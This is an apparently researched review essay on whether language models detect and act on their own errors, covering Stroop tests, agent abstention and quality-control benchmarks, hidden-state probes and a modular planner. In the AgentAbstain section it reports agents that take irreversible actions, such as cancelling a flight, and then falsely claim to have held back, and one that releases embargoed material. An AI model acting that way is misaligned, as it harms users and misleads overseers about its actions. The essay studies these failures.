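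Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, tested models on the Stroop task using images of coloured words in lists of increasing length. According to *AI fails classic attention test*, PNAS Nexus' summary of the version published in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o named 91% of mismatched colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held steady up to twenty words, then fell to 24% at forty. In one conversation, Claude received a list of ten mismatched words without instructions. It recognised the Stroop task, began it anyway and got three wrong.

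The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, concludes that the attention mechanism in these models is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflict and recommends adding something like human executive control. It reports that the models still read long lists almost perfectly and did very well when word and colour matched. But a model can get matching lists right by reading the words. Neither result shows that it could name forty colours in a row with no words present, which a list of coloured patches would test.

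The main figures also describe models from before March 2025, when the preprint appeared. PNAS Nexus reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, but those are 2025 models too. Together with the small gap in CogBattery's larger models, this supports a narrower conclusion than the abstract's: models of that period could often follow a rule that went against a habit once, but failed to keep following it over a long list.

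### When an agent should not act

Agents provide a more direct test, because they take actions they could have withheld. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ in one detail of the request, the tools or the surroundings. In one pair, a user wants a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version the agent should not carry out, the official registry lists the 2025 draft as the approved one.

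To score a run, a program searches the agent's log for the critical action, and a second language model judges whether the agent declined in its final message. If the task involves changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, both checks must agree. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. Acting at random can't score more than 25%.

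| | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should decline | Both tasks in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |

The 17 models averaged 45.7% on the paired score. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 tied for first place but behaved very differently. If every failure to act counts as a needless stop, which is only roughly true, the two have similar sensitivity (d' of about 1.7 and 1.5) and differ mainly in their criterion. Gemini is biased against stopping, with a c of about 0.46, while Claude's c is close to zero.

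The models barely adjusted their criterion for declining when a mistake would be more serious. They declined in 63.0% of runs on tasks that would change something and in 62.0% of runs on tasks that were only requests for information.

The agents' average paired score was highest when they lacked a tool they needed, at 67%, and lowest when two sources contradicted each other, at 28%. They also struggled with contradictory instructions. They rarely stopped when documents conflicted, although conflict between possible actions is one of the proposed warning signals in the brain.

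Some models stopped too late. Liu and colleagues describe a request to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. In the version the agent should decline, the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing this out, leaving the user with no reservation. Across all the tasks that agents should have declined, the agent acted and then claimed to have held back in 2.6% of runs (115). GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten runs on tasks that would change something.

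However, agents recognize a problem late much less often than they ignore it altogether. In 19.7% of runs the agent went ahead without ever objecting. In another 17.8% it withheld the action but did not tell the user, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure even though no harm was done. Where the problem became apparent only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the evidence. GPT-5.4, for instance, repeated a label that marked some material as confidential and under embargo, then produced the material.

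### Carrying on past a failed check

A model can have a warning in its record without understanding it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating the two by having agents calculate the warning themselves. It tested 13 models on 97 simulated quality-control projects in which each analysis is valid only if an earlier check has passed. For example, an engineer shouldn't estimate how many circuit boards a factory rejects before confirming that the inspectors agree on which boards are bad.

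An agent should continue ("go") after a check passes and stop or take another route ("no-go") after it fails. Peng and colleagues prepared data for 40 decision points, some that passed the check and some that failed it. The agents chose correctly in 92% of the go decisions but only 19% of the no-go decisions.

Misunderstanding the check explains only some of these errors. In 272 no-go decisions, the scorer confirmed that the agent had correctly reported the result of the check, but the agent still made the wrong choice in 201 of them.

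In the circuit-board project, OpenAI's GPT-6-astra calculated that the inspectors' agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.60 that the benchmark requires. It wrote that the inspection system was unreliable. Then it ran four more analyses on the inspectors' results, planning to label them "non-certifying". All 13 models calculated the agreement correctly and then continued with the project.

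An engineer might defend GPT-6-astra here, since its report included a warning not to rely on the extra figures. The scorer counts any forbidden calculation as an error, regardless of caveats in the report. Certified quality-control experts who reviewed a sample of decisions were more lenient. By their standard, the agents handled 75% of go decisions and 50% of no-go decisions correctly, a gap of 25 points. The strict scorer found a gap of 73 points in the same sample. The experts still estimated that the agents acted on invalid evidence in their reports at 47% of no-go decisions, with a margin from 31% to 61%. That is a serious failure rate, though much lower than the strict score suggests. The experts did not carry out the projects themselves, so nobody knows how often a human engineer would have stopped.

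Most of the models in DMAIC-Bench, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, are newer than those in AgentAbstain. Their overall scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.66, but the models that did the work better were not much better at stopping, and none got more than 25% of the no-go decisions right.

### Permission to stop

Peng and colleagues then added a paragraph to the agents' instructions, explaining that a project ending for a good reason counts as complete and that continuing past a failed check earns nothing.

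| | No-go right, before | No-go right, after | Go right, before | Go right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 25% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |

GPT-6-astra's result shows why go and no-go decisions both matter. The new paragraph looks very successful if we consider only the no-go column, but an agent that stopped at every check would score even higher there, at 100%. Pooling all the decisions can hide a failure to stop. The projects contain 52 no-go decisions and 248 go decisions, so an agent that never stopped would still get 83% of them right.

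With permission to stop, GPT-6-astra made about 29 more correct no-go decisions but about 37 fewer correct go decisions, so its total fell slightly, from roughly 215 to 207 out of 300. One needless stop can eliminate several correct go decisions, because an agent that has ended a project never reaches the later ones. Permission is worth giving if continuing past a failed check is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a mistake at a check that passed, which is probably true in a factory that might ship faulty parts.

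Claude Fable 5.1 had the better trade-off. It made many more correct no-go decisions without losing accuracy on go decisions, but it still missed more than half of the failed checks.

### How people and models think aloud

Most problems lack the established stopping rules that industrial projects have. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compared people and models on a wider range of problems. They recorded people thinking aloud about 30 problems, from puzzles with a definite answer to open-ended cases such as a friendship going wrong, and compared the resulting 1,346 transcripts with reasoning traces from 15 models on the same problems. They also analysed about 192,000 traces from 18 models. GPT-4.1 marked where each transcript or trace showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, including checking a step, judging overall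 progress and backtracking.

Checking and backtracking were both more common in the models' traces than in people's speech, which shows that the models had learned to produce the outward signs of reconsidering. Herd's argument implies that models will have picked up few of these habits, since people seldom write them down. The finding doesn't refute Herd, because people also leave well-practised steps unsaid, as Li and colleagues point out.

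The models were less good at timing their checks. In traces that led to wrong answers, they checked individual steps 71% less than in correct ones and evaluated their overall progress 44% less. People who were going wrong became less coherent and talked more about their own limits, for instance saying they weren't good at this kind of problem, while the models' wrong traces stayed nearly as coherent as their correct ones. Models also checked themselves much less on open-ended problems than on those with a definite answer, whereas people checked about equally on both.

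These are correlations, so they can't show that more checking would have corrected the wrong answers. A problem that is hard to check may also be hard to solve. In the larger collection, though, backtracking on algorithmic problems was correlated with failure, perhaps because models backtrack when their solution is already going wrong.

Li and colleagues also tried to improve the models' strategies. For each type of problem, they found the sequence of elements most closely associated with success and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn it into written advice. For dilemmas, the advice was to identify the competing positions, list possible resolutions, and then trace where each would lead. They placed the advice before the problem and tested 15 models, each on equal numbers of problems it had originally got right and wrong.

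Accuracy rose by 5.3 points in the five strongest models, from 59.0% to 64.3%. It hardly changed in the middle five and fell by 3.6 points in the weakest five, for an average gain of 0.9 points. Li and colleagues suggest that following a plan while solving a problem is itself demanding, so the weaker models lost more than they gained.

The strongest models improved most on dilemmas, by 18.8 points, so they evidently had abilities they did not use unprompted. For problems without a verifiable answer, however, the grader compared each response with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had written the advice. Some of the gain may therefore reflect answers that had become more like Claude's. The advice also organised the work from the start, so the experiment did not test whether a model can notice partway through that its approach is failing.

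### Bad instructions or a missing mechanism?

One reply is that the models can already stop, but their instructions discourage it. In the circuit-board project, for example, agents were asked whether the reject rate had held steady and how it compared with the factory's limit. An agent that calculated both after the failed check was answering those questions, although it had also been instructed to say when something could not be computed.

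An urge to finish is a plausible cause too, but it doesn't explain every error. At two of the 40 decision points, the agents had no reason to go back and repeat earlier work because a confirmation had succeeded, yet they did so in 23 of 39 cases. This looks more like a habit of running every available analysis than an urge to finish. Peng and colleagues call the general tendency "action bias" and avoid claiming a cause.

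To test the effect of the instructions more rigorously, they ran a preregistered follow-up. They took 16 decisions where the check failed, matched each with one where it passed, and tried five versions of the instructions on two models. With permission to stop, GPT-6-astra got both decisions right in an average of 10.0 of the 16 pairs, up from 2.3. An agent that stopped at random would average at most 4. GPT-6-astra was therefore using the results of the checks, and the reply is largely right for this model.

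It is less convincing for DeepSeek-v4-pro. With permission to stop, that model got fewer than 2 of 16 pairs right. Instead telling it that an analysis must not run if its precondition has failed raised its no-go accuracy by 25 points to 44% and barely changed its go accuracy. The same rule lowered GPT-6-astra's go accuracy by 42 points and raised its no-go accuracy by 12 points, though that gain is uncertain. Automatic reminders whenever a declared value failed a check raised DeepSeek's no-go accuracy by about 5 points, which could be chance.

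Both models often had the warning signal but lacked a reliable link from it to an interruption, with a threshold suited to the task. In the main test, GPT-6-astra correctly reported the result of the check in 31 no-go decisions but chose the right route in only 9 of them. DeepSeek-v4-pro reported it correctly in 27 and chose the right route in 7 of those. An instruction can supply part of this link, but wording that helps one model can make another stop too often.

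A stop-and-reconsider mechanism could still help present models, though less than the headline scores imply, and nothing in these experiments favours a brain-like mechanism over clearer instructions. In a smaller set of genetics projects, Peng and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a protocol that spelled out the consequences of a failed check. The models got 62 of 72 no-go decisions and 288 of 306 go decisions right. The subject and other features of the projects had also changed, so the protocol may not fully explain the results. But when a second version kept the numerical thresholds and left out the consequences, correct no-go decisions at one of the checks fell from four out of six to none.

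## Do models carry an internal signal that something is wrong?

In the quality-control projects, the warning was a number in the agent's record, but most mistakes come with no such number. A misremembered date, for example, looks much like a correct one in the text, so the trigger for a stop has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is the model's own computation.

### Reading correctness from hidden states

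In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trigger in six reasoning models with downloadable weights. These models often reach an answer, check it and try another approach, so one reasoning trace can contain several intermediate answers. The team split each trace where words such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each piece and compared it with the correct one. Each example in the resulting dataset paired the hidden state at a piece's last token with a label of right or wrong.

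The probe turns a hidden state e into a probability p that the answer is right:

$$p = \sigma\big(\text{ReLU}(eW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2\big)$$

Training adjusts W and b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because most intermediate answers are right, the training formula reweights the examples so that the probe doesn't learn to predict success every time. A plain weighted sum of the hidden state often worked as well as the probe's full formula, so extracting the information doesn't always require a complex calculation.

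Zhang and colleagues tested the probes on new problems using two measures. The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Like d', it measures how well a signal separates the two, regardless of where the threshold is set. The *calibration error* is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of answers that are right. On problems from the same source as the training examples, the AUC was usually above 0.7 and reached 0.9 for one of the larger models. The calibration error was 0.10 or less in 21 of 24 combinations of model and subject.

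The results varied more when a probe was applied to another subject. The table gives the AUC for one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Probe trained on | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) | Competition maths (AIME) | Logic (KnowLogic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| Harder maths | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
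| Logic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

A probe trained on school maths does almost as well on harder maths but is close to guessing on logic puzzles. The logic probe ranks the competition answers well, yet its probabilities are off by 31 points on average. A system that stopped whenever the probability fell below a fixed level would therefore stop at the wrong times, even though the ranking behind it was good. (The competition test had only 30 problems, so those figures are rough.)

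Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to end reasoning early. They ran R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the MATH problems, scored each intermediate answer, and accepted the first one whose probability passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, nearly the same as the 88.6% without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.90, it used 19% fewer tokens and accuracy stayed at 88.6%. When both methods used the same number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe.

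The model kept working after its hidden states already indicated that it had a correct answer, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it fails to use this information. But they tested only one model on one set of problems, and they used high scores to end the reasoning but did not use low scores to make the model reconsider.

A warning is more useful if it comes before the mistake is complete, and the probe gave some advance notice. It correctly classified about 65% of upcoming answers after the first tenth of an attempt and 79% near the end. Those percentages are hard to interpret because always predicting success would have scored about 77%, the share of this model's intermediate answers on MATH that were right. The AUC, which doesn't have this problem, also rose as the model neared its answer.

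### How a model detects its own wrong answer

A probe shows what a researcher can read from a model, which may differ from what the model uses. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) directly tested what a model uses. They had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions without reasoning, showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct, then asked for a second answer.

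Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. If rejecting an answer counts as a stop, its hit rate was 32% and its false-alarm rate 2%. That gives a d' of 1.67, almost the same as that of the imaginary System A, which caught 80% of errors. Gemma caught far fewer because its criterion, about 1.34, was strongly biased against stopping. It rejected answers more often when they were presented as someone else's.

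Catching an error also did not guarantee that the model would fix it. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, but only about a third of its changed answers were right. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

The paper explains error detection with a theory from the neuroscience of decision-making. If a single signal both selects an answer and rates it, the selected answer always gets the highest rating, so the system can never detect its own errors. Detecting an error requires a second evaluation that is at least partly independent. Gemma's behaviour fits this theory. When Gemma answered wrongly, the probability it had assigned to the answer's tokens did not predict whether it would reject the answer (AUC 0.48), but the confidence it had stated in words did (0.74).

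Kumaran and colleagues found Gemma's evaluation of the answer at the newline token that follows it. A probe on the hidden state there predicted, with an AUC of 0.99, whether Gemma would go on to accept or reject the answer. The best combination of outward signs, which included whether the answer was right, reached 0.91. A language model's computation at each token cannot draw on later tokens, and the request to check the answer comes after the newline, so the evaluation was evidently there before the request.

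The newline also contained some information about which errors Gemma could fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, a probe predicted whether the change fixed the error with an AUC of 0.61, while the outward signs predicted this no better than guessing. The probe's signal was weak here, but much stronger when Gemma was correcting planted wrong answers (AUC 0.81 to 0.86).

To find out whether Gemma uses the state at the newline, the team intervened on 1,000 questions. They first blurred the answer by replacing its tokens with an average over other answers, which left nothing specific to judge and reduced d' from 1.17 to 0.09. Then they repeated the run with the blurred answer but restored the original hidden state at one position in one layer. Researchers call this *activation patching*. The share of the lost sensitivity that comes back is

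$$\text{recovery} = \frac{d'_{\text{patched}} - d'_{\text{blurred}}}{d'_{\text{original}} - d'_{\text{blurred}}}$$

Restoring the newline raised d' to 0.89, so the recovery was 0.80 / 1.08, or 74%. In a complementary *ablation* test, the team left the answer intact and replaced the hidden state at one position with an uninformative average.

| Position | Best recovery when restored | Lowest d' when ablated |
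|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | about 100% | −0.21 |
| Newline after the answer | 74% | almost unchanged |
| Last token of the prompt | about 107% | 0 |

The newline is therefore sufficient for most of the error detection but not necessary. The last token of the answer seems to hold a second copy of the evaluation. At layer 27, ablating that token alone left a d' of 0.82, and ablating the newline as well lowered it to 0.31. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another company, showed the same pattern.

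The patching shows that the information Gemma needs to judge the answer passes through the newline, but it can't fully establish whether the judgement has already been made by then. The restored state may carry a copy of the answer along with an evaluation of it, and later layers could use that copy to do the judging.

The same experiment shows that information a probe can read may play no part in what the model does. Probes could also predict Gemma's verdict at two positions after the newline, but restoring those positions recovered nothing. Nobody has run this restoration test on the states that Zhang and colleagues used.

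### Competing answers

Conflict between possible actions is a proposed warning signal in the brain. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) looked for an equivalent by giving models questions with a false hint, such as the claim that the capital of France is New York. They call an answer a "belief" if the hidden states encode it, whether or not the model outputs it. To read a hidden state, they copied it into a second run of the same model, with a prompt that invites a description, and checked whether the answer appeared in the resulting text.

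For each position i in the reasoning, let φ be the share of layers from which an answer can be read this way. The conflict between answers b₁ and b₂ is

$$c_i = \phi(i,b_1)\;\phi(i,b_2)\;\big(1 - |\phi(i,b_1) - \phi(i,b_2)|\big)$$

If Paris and New York both score 0.8, the conflict is 0.64. If they score 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.018. If both score 0.2, it is only 0.04, although they are evenly matched. Entropy, the conflict measure from the brain models, depends only on each city's share of the total score, so it would be at its maximum in that last case.

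The team measured this score in Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions, under two opposite instructions about what to do if the user's claim contradicted the model's knowledge.

| Instruction | User's false claim adopted, low conflict | User's false claim adopted, high conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the user | 39% | 53% |
| Trust your own knowledge | 11% | 7% |

The model followed the instruction more closely in both cases when there was more conflict. This would be expected if conflict triggered more control, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues describe it as a correlation, and the first row has a simpler explanation. A high score requires the false answer to be strongly present in the hidden states, which by itself should make the model more likely to give it. That explanation fits the second row less well, because the false answer became less common there, but the change amounts to only a handful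 of answers.

In another test, the two larger models reported how strongly their hidden states encoded an answer, using a three-level scale they could learn only from examples. They were right 42–54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and each predicted its own states better than the other model's. When the team injected a hidden state that encoded the false answer, Gemma reported the highest level for that answer in 47% of cases, up from 17%. The models therefore have some access to these signals, but it is far from precise.

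The experiment doesn't show that conflict slowed the model or made it reconsider. In Wiecki and Frank's brain model, conflict raises the threshold for every action until a better one is ready. Testing for a similar effect in a language model would mean artificially increasing the conflict and measuring whether the model checks or changes its answer more often.

### "Dopamine neurons"

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) describe the most direct parallel to the brain's learning signal in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They use "neuron" to mean a single number in the hidden state. They looked for *value neurons*, which predict whether the model will eventually reach a right answer, and *dopamine neurons*, which predict how much the latest step has changed its chance of doing so.

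They found the value neurons by training a probe on the whole hidden state and then removing the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe did about as well with less than 1% of its inputs. Setting these neurons to zero in a single layer cut one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four layers tested separately. Removing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.6%. In a further test in one layer, zeroing the value neurons hardly reduced recall of simple facts.

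This shows that the neurons matter for reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that they represent value. A few coordinates in a language model's hidden state often have unusually large values, and removing those could cripple the model regardless of what they encode. Xu and colleagues list the overlap between these coordinates and the value neurons as an unresolved confound and call the experiments preliminary. The value neurons were also modest predictors. They reached an average AUC of 0.67 when read before the model had written anything, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question.

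For the dopamine neurons, the team needed to know how each paragraph had changed the model's prospects. They stopped the model after each paragraph, had it complete the solution several times from there, and took the share of right answers as the value. The prediction error for paragraph t is then

$$\delta_t = \gamma\,\hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1})$$

where V̂ is the estimated value, s is the text so far and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, if eight of ten completions succeed before a paragraph and only two of ten succeed after it, δ is −0.6 and the paragraph probably contains a mistake. The team trained a second probe to predict δ from the hidden state, and again a small share of the inputs was enough. In one example, a single neuron's activity dropped just as the model made a logical error.

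The formula resembles the brain's reward prediction error, but that doesn't mean the two do the same job. In OpAL, δ changes the Go and NoGo weights, so a disappointment makes the same action less likely next time. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it writes, and the study doesn't show that the dopamine neurons changed them during training. The researchers computed δ from extra completions that the model never saw, then searched for neurons that correlated with it. A neuron that responds to confused or unusual text could also correlate with δ. There is also no evidence that a drop in the dopamine neurons' activity makes the model pause. When the researchers silenced value neurons, the dopamine neurons lost their predictive power, which suggests that the two are connected but doesn't show that either makes the model stop.

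The probe can still be useful to a system built around the model. Xu and colleagues had three models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the one the dopamine probe scored highest. Accuracy averaged 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the choice was random and 67.3% when it was based on the model's own estimate of being right. This helps with choosing between alternatives, a weakness Herd had pointed out, although the search program made the choice rather than the model. It is less clear how well the probe would work as an alarm, because the team trained and tested it only on paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points. An alarm would also have to run on all the other paragraphs, where its false-alarm rate is unknown.

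### Errors that models could have corrected

A model that fails to correct a mistake may be unable to recognise it, or may have the necessary knowledge but not apply it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these two explanations by putting the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In Tsui's example, a user asks what 1 + 1 is, and "The answer is 3" appears either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. The model corrects the mistake when it is in the user's message, but ends its reply without correcting it when the mistake is its own.

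Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The measure is 0% when the source of an error makes no difference and 100% when the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. Fourteen models without reasoning training averaged 64.5%, meaning they reached the right answer only about a third as often when the mistake appeared as their own as when it appeared elsewhere. The errors ranged from trivial sums to flawed steps in long solutions.

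Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 12% to 87%, about the same as with the mode on. The models evidently had the knowledge and needed only the added word to use it.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In ordinary instruction-following datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections of text by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 examples from one of those collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and reasoning models, which pick up such words in training, have little or no blind spot. Because the blind spot is measured as a ratio, a model can have a small one and still correct itself poorly. On the most realistic errors, the retrained Llama reached the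 right answer 23% of the time when the mistake was its own and 30% when it was the user's.

The blind spot is also weak evidence of how often models leave their own mistakes uncorrected in normal use. Tsui planted the errors and states explicitly that the 64.5% figure is a property of this design. When mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected were presented as the user's text, the models caught 4.3–10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to catch, since they may have known enough to catch some of the others too, but it is much smaller than 64.5%.

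Another limit is that every problem in the three test sets contains an error, so the score measures only how often a model catches one. It doesn't measure how often "Wait" makes a model abandon a right answer, so we can't tell whether the word improves sensitivity to errors or only lowers the threshold for changing an answer.

Tsui also steered two small models using the average difference between their hidden states in the two conditions, which represents whether an error is in the model's own text or a user's message. Shifting the hidden states toward the user-message condition made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state in this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

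This success contrasts with *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which also found early signs of error in the hidden states that didn't show in the text. Four attempts to use these signs by intervening in the model's computation failed, and the paper concludes that the signals are "diagnostic rather than causal", though another method might still work. The difference would make sense if a direction that encodes "this step is wrong" has no built-in connection to correcting it, while the direction for a user's text triggers a well-practised habit of correcting other people. The paper suggests training models to act on their error signals.

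Some models act on internal error signals without showing it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the traces of several DeepSeek-R1 models working on school maths. In 55–78% of cases, the models reached the right final answer although the error remained in the trace, and they openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly corrected 43% of the errors in school maths and 82% in harder problems. Counting words such as "wait" can therefore miss much of a model's self-correction. A silent correction also leaves the false step in the trace, where a person or another program may rely on it.

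### From confidence to action

The clearest case of an internal signal that does affect behaviour is the decision whether to answer at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from the probability it assigned to the chosen option. Then they asked the same questions with an extra option to abstain. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the difficulty of the question or its wording did. The relationship followed a curve of the form

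$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{T - C}{\tau}\right)$$

where C is the confidence, T is the threshold and τ sets how gradual the change is. For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and τ about 20 points. It would abstain half the time at a confidence of 77%, about 73% of the time at 57%, and about 27% of the time at 97%.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the team built a steering vector from the difference between confident and unconfident states in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, so the vector changed how readily Gemma answered much more than how well it chose which questions to answer.

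The steering shows that something in these states controls abstention, but the vector may not isolate confidence. The researchers built the vector by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred answering over abstaining with cases where it preferred answering only weakly. Adding the vector could therefore directly change the model's choice between the two. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifting probability between answering and abstaining, and a quarter from a change in the decision rule.

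The link from confidence to action also depended on the model and the wording. The team left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, which set an explicit threshold, Gemma rarely abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The team then tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of the 20 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions. Abstaining is also easier than interrupting because, as in the go/no-go task, there is no action under way to cancel.

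In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas and, on most of the questions, let them keep or withdraw their answer after giving it. The *withdraw delta* is the share of wrong answers a model withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew (the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate), so a model that withdraws every answer or none scores zero.

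Eight models withdrew answers selectively, led by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a delta of 39 points. Five, including four Gemini models, kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were right. Accuracy was a poor predictor of selective withdrawal. GLM-5 was the most accurate of the models Cacioli ranked but came ninth for selective withdrawal, while Claude Haiku 4.5 came thirteenth for accuracy and second for selective withdrawal.

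These are single runs, and moving the cut-offs between the groups by five points would reclassify about half the models. Cacioli also acknowledges that the question may measure response style as much as self-monitoring.

Cacioli describes the models that keep almost every answer as consistent with "monitoring without control", meaning that they detect their errors but don't act on them. The data fit equally well with no monitoring at all, because the battery records only what the models do. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers in the battery, yet in AgentAbstain it separated the tasks it should decline from those it should carry out as well as any model tested. It can evidently act on some warning signals, so in the battery it either had none about its answers or didn't use them. Finding out which would require probing the same model on the same questions, to measure whether its hidden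 states distinguish the wrong answers it keeps from the right ones.

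## Does building in modules named after brain regions help?

If a model often fails to act on its own warnings, one remedy is to let one component propose each action and let another block it. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes such a system, the *Modular Agentic Planner* (MAP), whose division of labour is based partly on the brain. MAP has six modules. Each is a copy of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, with its own instructions and usually a few worked examples.

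The Actor proposes actions, and the Monitor checks that they obey the rules. The Predictor works out where an action would lead, and the Evaluator estimates how far that is from the goal. A TaskDecomposer sets an intermediate goal, and an Orchestrator decides when the system has reached it. Mondal and colleagues liken the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex and the other modules, except the Actor, to parts of the prefrontal cortex.

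They also had a practical reason for a separate Monitor. Momennejad and others had earlier asked language models to find their way around a building described in text. The models often tried to move between rooms with no connecting door, although they identified the same route as impossible when asked about it separately.

### One rejected move

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. GPT-4 had probably read about the puzzle, so Mondal and colleagues disguised it as three lists of numbers. A number can move only from the end of its list, and only to a list whose numbers are all smaller. The goal is for list C to contain 0, 1 and 2 in that order.

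Suppose A is empty, B contains 1, and C contains 0 and 2. The Monitor's prompt uses this position for its worked examples, which show how a rejection should go:

1. The Actor proposes moving 0 from C to B.
2. The Monitor checks the first rule. The last number in C is 2, so 0 can't move yet.
3. It checks the second rule. B contains 1, which is larger than 0, so the move breaks this rule too.
4. It rejects the move, and its explanation goes back to the Actor.
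5. The Actor proposes moving 2 from C to B instead. This obeys both rules, so the Monitor accepts it.

The loop repeats until the Actor has two different valid moves or the Monitor has run ten times. Suppose the second valid move takes 2 from C to A. The Monitor accepts both moves, but the second is better because it leaves the puzzle two moves from the end rather than three. The Predictor and Evaluator have to find that difference by searching two moves ahead.

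MAP therefore has a warning signal, an interruption and a source of alternatives, but it doesn't learn from consequences. The Monitor applies rules from its prompt, and a rejected move doesn't affect what the Actor proposes in the next puzzle. If the Monitor hasn't accepted a proposal by the end of the loop, the program uses the Actor's last one anyway.

### How much the Monitor contributed

Mondal and colleagues compared MAP with several other ways of using GPT-4. In multi-agent debate, several copies of the model discuss a solution without separate roles. Tree-of-thought searches through possible steps, using one prompt to generate them and another to evaluate them.

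| Method | Three disks: solved | Three disks: invalid moves | Four disks: solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only (zero-shot) | 11% | 30% | 2% |
| Two worked examples | 46% | 12% | 1% |
| Worked examples with reasoning | 42% | 22% | 5% |
| Multi-agent debate | 25% | 24% | 1% |
| Tree-of-thought | 6% | 14% | 0% |
| MAP | 74% | 0% | 24% |

MAP solved nearly seven times as many three-disk problems as GPT-4 did from instructions alone. Momennejad highlights this comparison in *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, a talk on the study. But when GPT-4 was also given two worked examples, MAP solved only 1.6 times as many, or about 18 of the 24 test problems compared with about 11.

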